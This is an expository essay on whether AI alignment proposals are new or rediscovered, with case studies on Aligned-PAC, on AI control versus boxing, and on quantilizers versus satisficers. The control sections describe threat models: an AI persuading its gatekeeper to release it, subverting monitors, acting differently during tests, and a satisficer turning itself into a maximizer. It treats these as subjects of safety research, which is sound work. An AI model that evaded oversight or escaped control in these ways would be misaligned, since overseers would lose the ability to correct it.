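# Rediscovery and genuine novelty in AI alignment proposals

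## What makes an alignment proposal new?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that other authors define it differently.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, when researchers who feared that advanced AI might seize control from people began to use it. The phrase now has at least three meanings. An engineer who calls a chatbot aligned usually means that it reliably does what its developers intend. A critic may call a recommender system misaligned because it polarizes its users, even if it does exactly what its designers asked.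 To a researcher worried about takeover, a system is misaligned if it works toward some undesirable outcome in the world, perhaps while hiding this. These aims can conflict. Reducing factual errors makes a chatbot more useful, but, as Jha and colleagues point out, someone who fears takeover may not welcome a more competent system unless other safeguards come with it. Two proposals can therefore both be called alignment proposals but address different dangers.

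An alignment proposal describes a method for making an AI system do what people want or for keeping it safe, or it describes a problem in doing so and a plan for researching it. Proposals range from a few paragraphs on a forum to work with theorems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses each proposal on four questions: whether a system that did perfectly on the training objective would be one we want (outer alignment), whether training would produce a system that pursues that objective (inner alignment), whether a team could train this way without falling far behind its rivals, and whether the trained system would perform as well as theirs. These questions are about whether a proposal would work. Whether it is new is a separate question that people have studied much less.

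Many proposals resemble older ideas. AI control, which is research on safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system tries to defeat them, resembles boxing, the older idea of limiting a system's contact with the world. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-looking fraction of a trusted set of actions, which resembles satisficing (settling for good enough). Eliciting latent knowledge (training a model to report what it knows) resembles ontology identification, the search for the parts of an AI's model of the world that correspond to things people care about. AI safety via debate has two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, which resembles a courtroom trial or the interactive proofs of computer science. The older idea in each pair is a candidate precursor. A precursor is an earlier work that contains all or part of a later proposal, whether or not the later authors knew of it.

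One reason to care whether a proposal is new is credit. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) observed that few scientists stay calm on learning that a result of long, hard work is "only" a rediscovery. Wasted effort probably matters more, and Merton's own subject is an example. For at least a century and a half, writers had kept rediscovering that separate people often make the same discovery, without developing the idea, which Merton described as "condemned to repetition without extension".

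A restated proposal also inherits the objections to the original. In the forum discussion *Scary demos isn’t exciting as Deep Science but its influence on policy*, a commenter asked what someone should do if they see several major "defeaters" for the project of aligning advanced AI and explain them to tens or hundreds of newcomers, who keep falling to them anyway. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible. Finally, novelty matters for estimating how many workable approaches nobody has yet stated, because counting old ideas under new names as discoveries makes the supply of ideas seem larger than it is.

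### Four counts of comparison

The most explicit recent definitions of novelty come from people building software to judge research ideas. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) count an idea as novel if it differs from every relevant paper they retrieve in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or if it combines these in a unique way or applies them in a new domain. For alignment, we also need to compare a proposal with its precursor on a fourth count, the promised behavior of the system, because that promise is so much of what an alignment proposal offers.

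- The problem: what the proposal would prevent or achieve.
- The mechanism: the step that does the work.
- The guarantee: what follows if the proposal's assumptions hold, and what those assumptions are. Many proposals guarantee nothing, which is worth recording.
- The setting and evidence: what kind of AI system the proposal is for, and what anyone has tested.

A proposal can be new in some respects and old in others, so a single verdict of "novel" or "not novel" loses most of the information. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a test of automatically generated research ideas, scores the novelty of the problem and the method separately. Novelty of setting is the hardest to judge. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) has the judge decide whether anyone has already applied the method to the task at hand, even if the method exists elsewhere. *TIGER* (2026) does not count merely changing an application label,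 renaming or paraphrasing as a contribution. If a proposal applies to a language model a safeguard that someone described in 2005 for an imaginary superintelligence, it could count as new under the first set of rules but not the second. It is more sensible to say that the setting is new and the mechanism is old. The evidence from a real model may still be the most valuable contribution anyone has made to the idea.

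People disagree about novelty even when the rules are clear. In a study by Shahid and colleagues, two of the researchers sorted 51 ideas into novel, moderately novel and not novel. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then dropped the middle category and judged another 51 ideas, some of them repeats, against only the papers provided. Agreement rose only to 0.68. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one judge had overlooked a detail in a paper. Misreading an earlier paper seems to be as much of a hazard as having the wrong concept of novelty.

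A recent proposal is new on some counts but not others. In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed Aligned-PAC learning in *Alignment via Generalization*. It addresses the gap between what we train a system to do and what we want it to do, a problem they say is not new to machine learning. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. A model can improve its average score by predicting routine driving more accurately while getting worse at rare hazards.

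Their mechanism is to replace the single training objective with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement has a loss function $\ell$ (a measure of error), a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations, and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. For a requirement $t$, let $r_t(h)$ be the average loss of a model $h$ over that requirement's situations, and let $\tau_t$ be its threshold. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution from which the requirements come, training should make

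$$\Pr_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\,r_t(h) > \tau_t\,\right]$$

as small as possible. This is the chance that the model fails a requirement picked at random. Once the model meets a requirement, doing still better on it earns nothing, so smoother lane-keeping cannot pay for a missed hazard. The developers also hold some requirements back from training and test the model on them. Much of this has a pedigree, which the paper sets out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua name constrained learning as the direct predecessor of their individual requirements, and they adapt their training procedure from work on fair classification.

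Most of the new work is in the guarantee. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a finished model misses more than 5% of the requirements by more than 0.1 each. By the paper's formula, if testers draw 120 fresh requirements and check each on 35 fresh examples, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing all of them. This assumes that the testers draw the requirements independently from $\mathcal{T}$ and that nobody adjusts the model in response to the test. A separate theorem about training assumes that some model can meet essentially every requirement with some margin, and that the learning procedure finds a good enough model for any weighting of the requirements. Even then, it guarantees success only on the requirements used in training. On the fourth count, the setting is machine learning in general, and the evidence is proofs, with no experiments.

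Aligned-PAC is new only in part. It addresses an old problem with a mechanism built largely from acknowledged earlier work. Its theorems are new, but it has not been tried on a real system.

### Restatement, special case, refinement and new mechanism

A proposal is a restatement if an earlier work already contained its problem, mechanism and guarantee. Giving it a new name or applying it in a new setting does not make it new, though a restatement can still be worth publishing if the original was obscure or unclear.

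Fixing one of a general method's free choices gives a special case of that method. When two proposals are related this way, it helps to check which one is more general. Ordinary PAC learning ("probably approximately correct", a standard theory of learning from samples) is a special case of the newer Aligned-PAC, which reduces to it when all the probability is on a single requirement and the model is scored by its plain average loss. Containing an older theory is sometimes an achievement, but a broad enough framework contains nearly everything, so the test is what someone can now prove or build with the extra generality that they could not before.

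A refinement keeps a proposal's mechanism but makes weaker assumptions, gives a tighter bound, or uses fewer resources. The paper by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua contains a small example. It estimates how much worse a model does on the full population of requirements than on its training requirements. With the simplest estimator, the number of examples needed grows with the cube of the precision. Without changing the objective, a cleverer estimator of the same quantity reduces this to the square, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples instead of eight.

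A new mechanism is a step that the precursor lacked and that contributes to the result. Combinations are hard to classify by this definition. The reviewing instructions in *InnoEval* (2026) distinguish "A + B" from a tailored mechanism that makes A and B work together, and rate only the latter as significant. *TIGER*, however, cautions that separate studies of A and B do not amount to an earlier study of the two together. A combination may therefore be new but still a small step, depending on whether joining the parts required an idea.

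### The objection test

People can argue for a long time about which of these categories applies to a proposal. A quicker test is to check whether the standard objection to the older idea also defeats the new one without modification. If it does, the two ideas are the same in the ways that matter.

In an invented example, an old proposal rewards a tutoring program each time its pupil gets a test question right. A new proposal has a second AI system grade the pupil's answers and rewards the tutoring program according to the grades.

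If critics of an old proposal need a different objection to the new one, something in the mechanism has changed. The standard objection here, that the tutor can simply tell the pupil the answers, applies equally to both proposals. The second AI system may be convenient, since it can grade essays and never gets tired, but the tutor is still rewarded for answers it can give the pupil, so the two proposals are the same in the respect that matters. If the second system also wrote the questions, and did so only after the tutoring had ended, the tutor would have no answers to give. A critic would then need another objection, perhaps that the tutor would learn what sort of question the second system tends to ask and drill the pupil on those.

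This test works only if the objection identifies the specific step that fails. The objection that a clever enough AI would find a way around it applies to almost every proposal, so by that standard they would all count as the same proposal. The test also compares a proposal with only one precursor at a time, and a proposal that escapes the objection to one may still restate another. For example, setting an exam that the teacher has not seen is an old idea, even if it escapes the objection to a particular precursor.

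Aligned-PAC is partly new. The usual objection to training on a single objective is that the objective may leave out something people care about, and that a capable system will exploit the gap. Held-back requirements offer some protection, because a model that has merely learned to satisfy its training requirements will tend to fail the others. But if nobody put a requirement about some danger into the population of requirements, no sample from that population will test for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution, and that a large collection of near-duplicates may still leave important things out. They suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but note that it might have the same blind spots as the system under test. Their proposal still depends on somebody writing down what people want, as its precursors did,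 but it adds a way to catch a system that has learned only the requirements it trained on.

### Inheritance, rediscovery and hindsight

The four counts and the objection test compare the contents of proposals. How the later author came by the idea is a historical question. The author may have inherited it from earlier work, rediscovered it independently, or proposed something that merely resembles it.

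Inheritance means that the author learned the idea from the earlier source, directly or through others. Aligned-PAC is an easy case because it lists its predecessors. But a missing citation is weak evidence that the author found the idea independently. Merton coined the phrase "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing, and eventually forget, its source. A researcher can inherit an idea from a conversation or a textbook without learning who had it first.

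Independent rediscovery occurs when someone reaches an existing idea without having learned it from the earlier source. Merton wrote that separate scientists have made similar discoveries thousands of times, sometimes almost simultaneously and sometimes years apart. Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity was neglected for thirty-five years before other botanists arrived at similar results. Whether a proposal's author inherited the idea or found it alone has no bearing on whether the proposal would work, but it matters a great deal for estimating how many ideas remain, because only independent discoveries are evidence of how easy an idea is to find.

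Mere resemblance is a shared word, image or worry with no shared mechanism behind it. It is the easiest of the three to find, and hindsight makes it look more significant than it is. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner (1969) complained of histories that consist almost entirely of pointing out "anticipations" of later doctrines and crediting old writers with clairvoyance. One of his examples is the medieval writer Marsilius of Padua, whom admirers praised for his "remarkable anticipation" of Machiavelli. People also tend to find precursors close to home. The physicist Pierre Duhem searched for medieval forerunners of modern science, and many of those he found were French, like him, or had studied in Paris.

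Jha and colleagues note that Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines might "outstrip our feeble powers" and "take control". His warning outlines a problem but offers no mechanism for solving it, let alone a guarantee or a test. Turing anticipated the worry, but a reader who credits him with any particular method is reading the modern literature into his words.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a related warning about the word "alignment". When people judge alignment by outcomes, they can easily reconstruct the concept after the fact, so they should measure a system against intentions they fixed in advance. The same precaution works for precursors. A reviewer can write down the new proposal's mechanism and assumptions before opening the old text, and then ask whether a competent reader who had only the old text could have built what the proposal describes.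 If that reader would have needed to supply the central step, the old text did not contain it.

The opposite error is to declare a proposal original because a search found nothing. Earlier authors may have described the same idea in different words or in another field. *TIGER* rightly treats a lack of evidence as proof of neither novelty nor duplication.

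## Is AI control a new name for boxing?

The oldest text that closely resembles AI control comes from computer security and never mentions AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program can harm the customer by doing the job badly, or by doing it well but secretly passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson addressed only the leak. A customer who gets wrong answers at least has evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. The confinement problem is how to run any program so that it can send information only to its caller.

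Forbidding the program all contact with other programs would solve this, but Lampson thought total isolation "quite impractical". He therefore let a confined program call other programs if they were also confined, or if the customer trusted them not to leak the data or help another program leak it. Information can also escape through storage that others can read, through a legitimate output such as the bill, or through a covert channel, which is a side effect that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the machine. The customer would dictate what went into the bill and the covert channels. If enforcing this took too many resources, a customer willing to tolerate some leakage could accept a limit on the amount instead.

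### The box and its gatekeeper

Boxing applies confinement to a powerful AI, so that it can do little harm whatever its goals, but usually leaves one channel open to a human overseer. The AI could use that channel to argue with the overseer, a difficulty Lampson did not have to consider because his program could not argue with the customer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, set out the difficulty with boxing as a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single line to the programmers. The other concedes that this might hold an AI duller than a human, but says that a far smarter one would make its keepers want to release it. Yudkowsky tested this claim on volunteers who doubted it, in what he called the AI-box experiment. He played the AI and the volunteer played the gatekeeper in a private text chat that had to last at least two hours.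 If the gatekeeper did not release him, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers, in March and July 2002, let him out. In an email that July, Yudkowsky said he was keeping the transcripts secret so that readers could not tell themselves they would have held firm.

Yudkowsky eventually played five games, and Justin Corwin played 26. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, the person playing the AI often won, but not always. This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called his results "strictly anecdotal". The rules he wrote up after the second game also limit what the games can show. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and may not consult a committee. If the gatekeeper tests the AI or inspects its code, the person playing the AI supplies the results. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to the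 release, so persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape does not count. The games therefore test whether someone can persuade a determined person to release the AI, but not how well a box would work if its keepers could run real tests, or how dangerous the AI's ordinary output would be.

Academic work on boxing followed. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a more secure environment for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy inherited the problem from Lampson rather than rediscovering it. His description of covert channels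 in a later paper, *The AI containment problem*, repeated Lampson's almost word for word.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods for keeping a superintelligence safe into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Boxing is a form of capability control, which should make the system harmless "whatever its motivations might be", as Danaher (2014) put it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the main methods of capability control. Besides boxing, developers could give the system incentives to cooperate, limit its abilities or information, or set tripwires, which are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if the system crosses some line.

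### Why boxing was only a supplement

Hardly anyone who studied boxing recommended relying on it. An AI must interact with the world to be useful, and the reading-group guide notes that small interactions are hard to eliminate. Human overseers are another weak point. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that limits could help early in building a superintelligence, but that nobody should expect them to hold one "even for a short time".

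Even a secure box would be of limited use. The reading-group guide observes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, because someone less careful could build an unconstrained AI that overtakes the confined one. Danaher explains in a companion essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that Bostrom wanted safeguards of one kind or the other in place before an AI became superintelligent, since it might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

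That left boxing as a supporting measure. Yampolskiy hoped that confinement might delay harm while people benefited from the system, and later that it would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. *Catching Treacherous Turn* describes confinement as a low-quality solution that could still stop some treacherous AIs when added to other measures. It models the layers of a box on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants.

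### What AI control changed

Much of the recent interest in AI control began with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* calls on AI companies to adopt safety measures that prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if their AIs are misaligned and try to subvert those measures. The measures vary widely. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the UK's AI Security Institute mentions cybersecurity measures, monitoring by other AIs and audits by people.

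AI control addresses largely the same problem as boxing. Both assume that the system may be hostile, and neither lets safety depend on its goals. In a talk called *AI Control*, Shlegeris (2024), who runs Redwood Research, described the approach as reducing risk "by assuming misalignment". But the boxing literature mostly concerned superintelligence, whereas Redwood Research has in mind "early transformatively useful AIs" and thinks that companies can meet its standard for these without any fundamental research breakthrough. The attention to less capable systems is not wholly new, since Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) had already written guidelines for containing "intelligent programs of all levels".

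The mechanism differs mainly in how much contact with the world it allows. A boxed AI answers questions through a narrow channel. AI control is for systems that do real work, so the safeguards have to monitor and restrict a great deal of activity instead of preventing it. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* compares oversight to the guards in a prison and static defenses to the bars. Boxing relied mostly on static defenses, and AI control needs much more oversight. Lampson set aside the harm a program can do by doing its job badly, but that harm becomes central when the system produces so much work. A hostile AI could do damage through that work, and its overseers might not notice.

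Most parts of AI control have precedents, however. Bostrom's tripwires already combined testing with intervention. Carlsmith, following researchers at Redwood, calls an overseer trusted if one can assume it is not scheming to undermine the safety measures. This is very close to what Lampson meant by a trusted program. Lampson also recognized that a customer might accept a limited leak to get some use out of the program.

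AI control aims for a more modest guarantee than boxing did. A perfect box would make any AI harmless, but nobody knew how to build one, and Lampson had already admitted that no rigorous method was likely to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Control researchers try to show that particular safeguards would keep the risk from a particular system acceptably low, and they have to show this again if the system becomes more capable.

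The biggest change from boxing to AI control is in the evidence. The case for and against boxing rested on argument, supplemented by a few dozen role-playing games. AI control relies on experiments in which a red team, a group assigned to play the attacker, uses a stand-in AI to simulate what a hostile model would do. The earlier paper *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) was about how to build a container in which developers could safely test an AI whose motives they did not know. Control researchers also test the container itself. Their results depend on how realistically the stand-in simulates a hostile model, and UK AISI lists more realistic attackers and environments among the field's remaining needs.

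### Would the AI still talk its way out?

The standard objection to boxing is that a superintelligence would talk its way out. This objection does not defeat AI control as Redwood Research proposes it, because the systems in question are not superintelligent. Even the sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue grants that a box might hold a less intelligent AI. But the objection would not defeat a traditional box around the same system either, so we have to hold the AI constant to see whether the two mechanisms differ.

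If the AI has roughly human abilities, boxing is less secure than the dialogue suggests, since Yudkowsky, who is human, talked two people into opening the box. AI control has no single gatekeeper whose consent would set the system free. The system is already working under restrictions, and people are only some of the safeguards. Persuasion still matters, because an auditor who wrongly approves work makes a smaller version of the gatekeeper's mistake. But UK AISI treats this as something to measure, and says that evaluations may need to estimate how accurately people can audit unsafe behavior under time pressure. Yudkowsky's remark that humans "are not secure" was a reason to give up on boxing, but it gives control researchers a reason to find out how insecure people are and design the other safeguards accordingly.

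A critic of AI control therefore needs other objections. One good objection is Carlsmith's point that an AI's abilities are likely to be lopsided, so a system well short of superintelligence might still come up with strategies people cannot recognize. Another is that the tests may be too easy.

The old objection to boxing applies more broadly if the AI is superintelligent, because the AI doesn't have to persuade anyone if it can find a plan that nobody anticipates or notices. Carlsmith thinks that restricting a superintelligence could work in principle, but only with help from something superhuman at anticipating or recognizing such plans. If that help has to come from AIs that nobody trusts, he considers the situation "extremely dicey". He concludes that by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, we will probably also need a mature science of controlling its motivations, which is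 much the same advice that people gave about boxing.

### Old idea or new field?

Some people close to the field stress its continuity with older work. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Shlegeris for 80,000 Hours, credited Redwood Research with "a bit of a renaissance" in AI control, which implies that there was something to revive. Carlsmith discusses boxing and modern oversight under the same heading, as ways of restricting an AI's options for going rogue. The 2014 reading-group guide also supports this view. It suggests that an AI under capability control might help people reach a more stable situation, and cites a scheme by the researcher Paul Christiano for safely using an unfriendly AI to solve some problems. It also lists "devise uses for a malicious but constrained AI" as a possible research project. This is close to what AI control aimed to do a decade later, but the one-line suggestion doesn't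 explain how to do it.

Others emphasize what is new. UK AISI calls AI control "a nascent field", which would be an odd description if the field had begun in 1973. Redwood Research also thinks companies could meet its standard without a breakthrough, which is far more hopeful than anything Bostrom said about boxes.

AI control is partly a rediscovery and partly new. Its premise and most of its safeguards are old, and its closest precursor is capability control as a whole, of which boxing was only one method. But AI control adds a way to measure whether a set of safeguards holds up against a hostile model, which the older literature lacked. It also has a different, narrower goal than boxing, which turned a problem that most writers considered hopeless in the long run into one that engineers could start on.

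### How the field regards control in 2025 and 2026

AI control is now an established part of safety research, though few people expect it to be enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes control one of four research areas in a layered defense, along with risk assessment, building trustworthy systems and making society resilient to failures. It uses "control" broadly, to mean monitoring and intervention once a system is in use, whether or not the system is hostile. The same agenda includes boxing under the name "sandboxing", which means confining AI agents to controlled environments to contain their mistakes.

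The contributors also warn that AI systems' tendency to undermine control has become a major practical challenge for safety testing. A model that can detect tests may behave differently during them, which threatens the newest part of AI control, its reliance on measurement. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

Opinions about the long run have changed less. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any means. UK AISI's alignment team wrote in May 2025 that no known technical safeguard is reliable past artificial general intelligence, roughly the point at which AI matches people in all areas. The institute funds alignment research partly because it expects control methods to stop working reliably at some level of capability, when the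 task becomes too hard for human auditors. It already considers control measures critical to the safety of present systems. But in a job notice for people to stress-test these measures (applications due September 30, 2026), it said that whether they would catch a capable model attempting to cause harm "remains largely untested".

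## Is a quantilizer a kind of satisficer?

Satisficing was originally a theory about people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) criticized the "economic man" of standard theory, who works out the consequences of every option and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that anybody does this in complicated situations. In his alternative, a person uses an aspiration level to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and searches for an action that can lead only to satisfactory ones.

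One of Simon's examples is a homeowner who will sell for $15,000 or more, and so treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good. A minimum price is a sensible rule if offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, even though it looks irrational at first. Looking for a satisfactory option can also save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could be played in about $10^{24}$ ways. When he searched for clearly winning positions instead, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play from each of the two starting positions he tried.

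In a 1956 sequel, Simon wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not generally optimize. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviewed more than 60 years of later research and concluded that satisficing is typically worse than optimizing when people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but can be better when they do not. Satisficing in this sense suits an agent that cannot find the best option, whereas safety researchers became interested in it because they worry about systems that can find it.

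### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

The worry is again that a capable system will exploit whatever its goal leaves out, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. LessWrong (2020) uses "mild optimization" for the hope that an agent could pursue its goal in a "milder" way instead of maximizing it. A satisficer seems to pursue its goal in this way.

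Stuart Armstrong raised the best-known objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He imagined a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips in expectation. It would be satisfied once it was 90% sure that it had made ten, whereas a maximizer would keep making paperclips out of whatever it could get. But a maximizer with the same goal would achieve that goal at least as well as the satisficer. If the satisficer can modify itself and needs a complicated plan to reach its target, the easiest way may therefore be to become a maximizer and let the maximizer do the planning.

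A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, who wants at least nine paperclips in expectation, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expectation to nine.

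The title of Armstrong's post overstates his argument. Several commenters pointed out that a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change. Armstrong agreed, but thought that a permanently content satisficer would never get anything done. The more serious problem is that a satisficer has no reason not to become a maximizer or build one if that would meet its target. One commenter worried that a satisficer might build a maximizing helper that keeps going after the satisficer's target is met. The commenter had discussed this in a 2009 essay, so the standard objection to satisficing may itself be a rediscovery.

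Another commenter suggested giving the agent no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. The agent would then refuse a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, which Armstrong's satisficer might accept. Armstrong regarded this agent as a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It still has a reason to keep counting its paperclips, because it can always become slightly more certain that there are nine.

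### Taylor's quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, calls quantilization "a formalization of the idea of 'satisficing'". Taylor therefore inherited the idea rather than rediscovering it.

A quantilizer needs an estimate $U(a)$ of how useful each action $a$ would be, and a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives the probability of each action under some source that people trust. For example, $\gamma(a)$ might be the probability that a person would do $a$ in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions by $U$ and goes down the list until it has covered a fraction $q$ of the probability in $\gamma$. It then draws one of those actions at random, in proportion to $\gamma$. Its probability of choosing $a$ is

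$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If an action straddles the cutoff, it gets the remaining probability. When $q=1$, the quantilizer samples from its base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks, it comes closer to maximizing.

Let $c(a)$ be the harm from an action that $U$ leaves out, and suppose that $c(a)$ is never negative. The quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. If we multiply each action's probability by its cost and add up the results, we get

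$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it.

The assumption that $c$ is never negative matters. If some actions have hidden benefits, the base distribution may look harmless because its benefits cancel out its harms, and a quantilizer could lose the benefits and keep the harms. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) makes the assumption explicit by treating Taylor's original setting as the case where anything the stated utility leaves out can only be bad.

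Taylor also showed that if all we know about the hidden cost is that the base distribution keeps it tolerable, no agent with this guarantee gets more expected utility than a quantilizer. Suppose we require an agent's expected cost to be at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution for every possible non-negative cost. One possible cost is zero for every action except one, so the agent cannot make any single action more than $1/q$ times as likely as $\gamma$ does. To get the most expected utility within this limit, the agent should give the top-ranked action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second, and so on until no probability is left, which is what a quantilizer does.

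### A thousand actions, one of them catastrophic

Suppose a system can take 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution. One would be catastrophic, but the utility estimate wrongly ranks it first.

| Decision rule | Actions it might choose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the base distribution | All 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | Top 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | Top 10 | 0.1 |
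| Maximizer | Top 1 | 1 |
| Satisficer | Any that meet its aspiration level | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |

The 0.01-quantilizer is 100 times as likely to cause the catastrophe as the base distribution, which is the most the bound allows. The resulting 10% chance is still alarming. The bound limits risk only relative to the base distribution, so it isn't very reassuring unless the base distribution is much safer than the one here. If the catastrophic action had a one-in-a-million chance under $\gamma$, the same quantilizer would choose it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

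Alex Altair asked in 2023 why quantilizers do not also discard the highest-ranked actions, in a post listed in *Mild Optimization*, GreaterWrong's index of forum writing on the subject. Doing so would have prevented the catastrophe here, but the catastrophic action might just as well have ranked twentieth. Discarding the top actions gives up utility without improving the worst case, unless we have some reason to think that the errors are concentrated there. That is often plausible, since an absurdly high score can be a sign that something is wrong with the scoring, but Taylor's bound does not need this extra assumption.

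The satisficer's result depends on the order in which it considers its options, which Simon's theory does not specify. Suppose 50 actions meet its aspiration level, including the catastrophic one. The satisficer will choose the catastrophic action only if it considers that action before the other 49.

Now suppose the satisficer draws actions at random from $\gamma$ and takes the first that meets its aspiration level. Each of the 50 acceptable actions is equally likely to be chosen, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.02. This satisficer is a quantilizer with $q=0.05$. In general, a satisficer that searches at random from a base distribution behaves like a quantilizer whose $q$ is the probability that a random action is good enough. By this definition, a quantilizer is a kind of satisficer with a specified search method.

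A satisficer still differs from a quantilizer because its standard is fixed, so $q$ changes with the situation. If only the catastrophic action meets that standard, the satisficer will keep drawing until it finds that action, and will be as dangerous as a maximizer. A quantilizer fixes $q$ instead, so its standard varies. It may choose a mediocre action if the top 1% of actions are mediocre, but its bound always holds.

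### Does the old objection still apply?

MIRI replies to Armstrong's objection in its announcement, granting that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice but not that it is necessarily a good way to quantilize. Building a maximizer is an action like any other, so if a person would do it with a probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer will do it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, however highly it ranks that action. The objection works only if the base distribution already makes building maximizers fairly likely. It could if it came from the behavior of machine learning engineers, some of whom build powerful optimizers as part of their work.

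One critic saw a different precursor, boxing. Choosing the best of 100 random options takes about 6.6 bits of information, and in general a quantilizer has about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of choice. The critic argued that a quantilizer is therefore roughly a perfect optimizer that may send only a very short message, which is a form of boxing, an approach MIRI was already dissatisfied with. The comparison shows how little freedom a quantilizer has. But a boxed optimizer could send any short message, including one that nobody would ever think of sending, whereas a quantilizer mostly chooses among actions that its base distribution makes reasonably likely.

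Quantilization addresses an old problem, but its mechanism, guarantee and evidence are partly new. Like earlier proposals to use satisficing for safety, it is meant to stop a capable system from pushing an imperfect goal to extremes. (Simon had a different motive.) Settling for a good enough action is also old, but the base distribution is new, and so is the bound that follows from it. Simon's procedure guarantees a satisfactory outcome if the search succeeds, but it guarantees nothing about harms that the standard of satisfaction leaves out. Taylor's evidence was mathematical, so in 2015 nobody knew how well the idea would work in a real system.

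Some later work stays closer to Simon. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents whose goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. If the target is nine paperclips, expecting ten is as much a failure as expecting eight, so the agent has no reason to overshoot. Such an agent doesn't need a trusted base distribution, but it also lacks the bound that a quantilizer gets from having one.

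### Two weaknesses

MIRI acknowledged that a quantilizer "is not a magic bullet" and depends heavily on the base distribution. The obvious source for this distribution is human behavior, but an accurate model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. If the model is less accurate, some of the variety in its predictions comes from its own mistakes, and no one trusts those actions. People could deliberately randomize what they do, though it isn't clear how. Another suggestion is to construct the distribution artificially, giving less probability to actions with a larger impact on the world.

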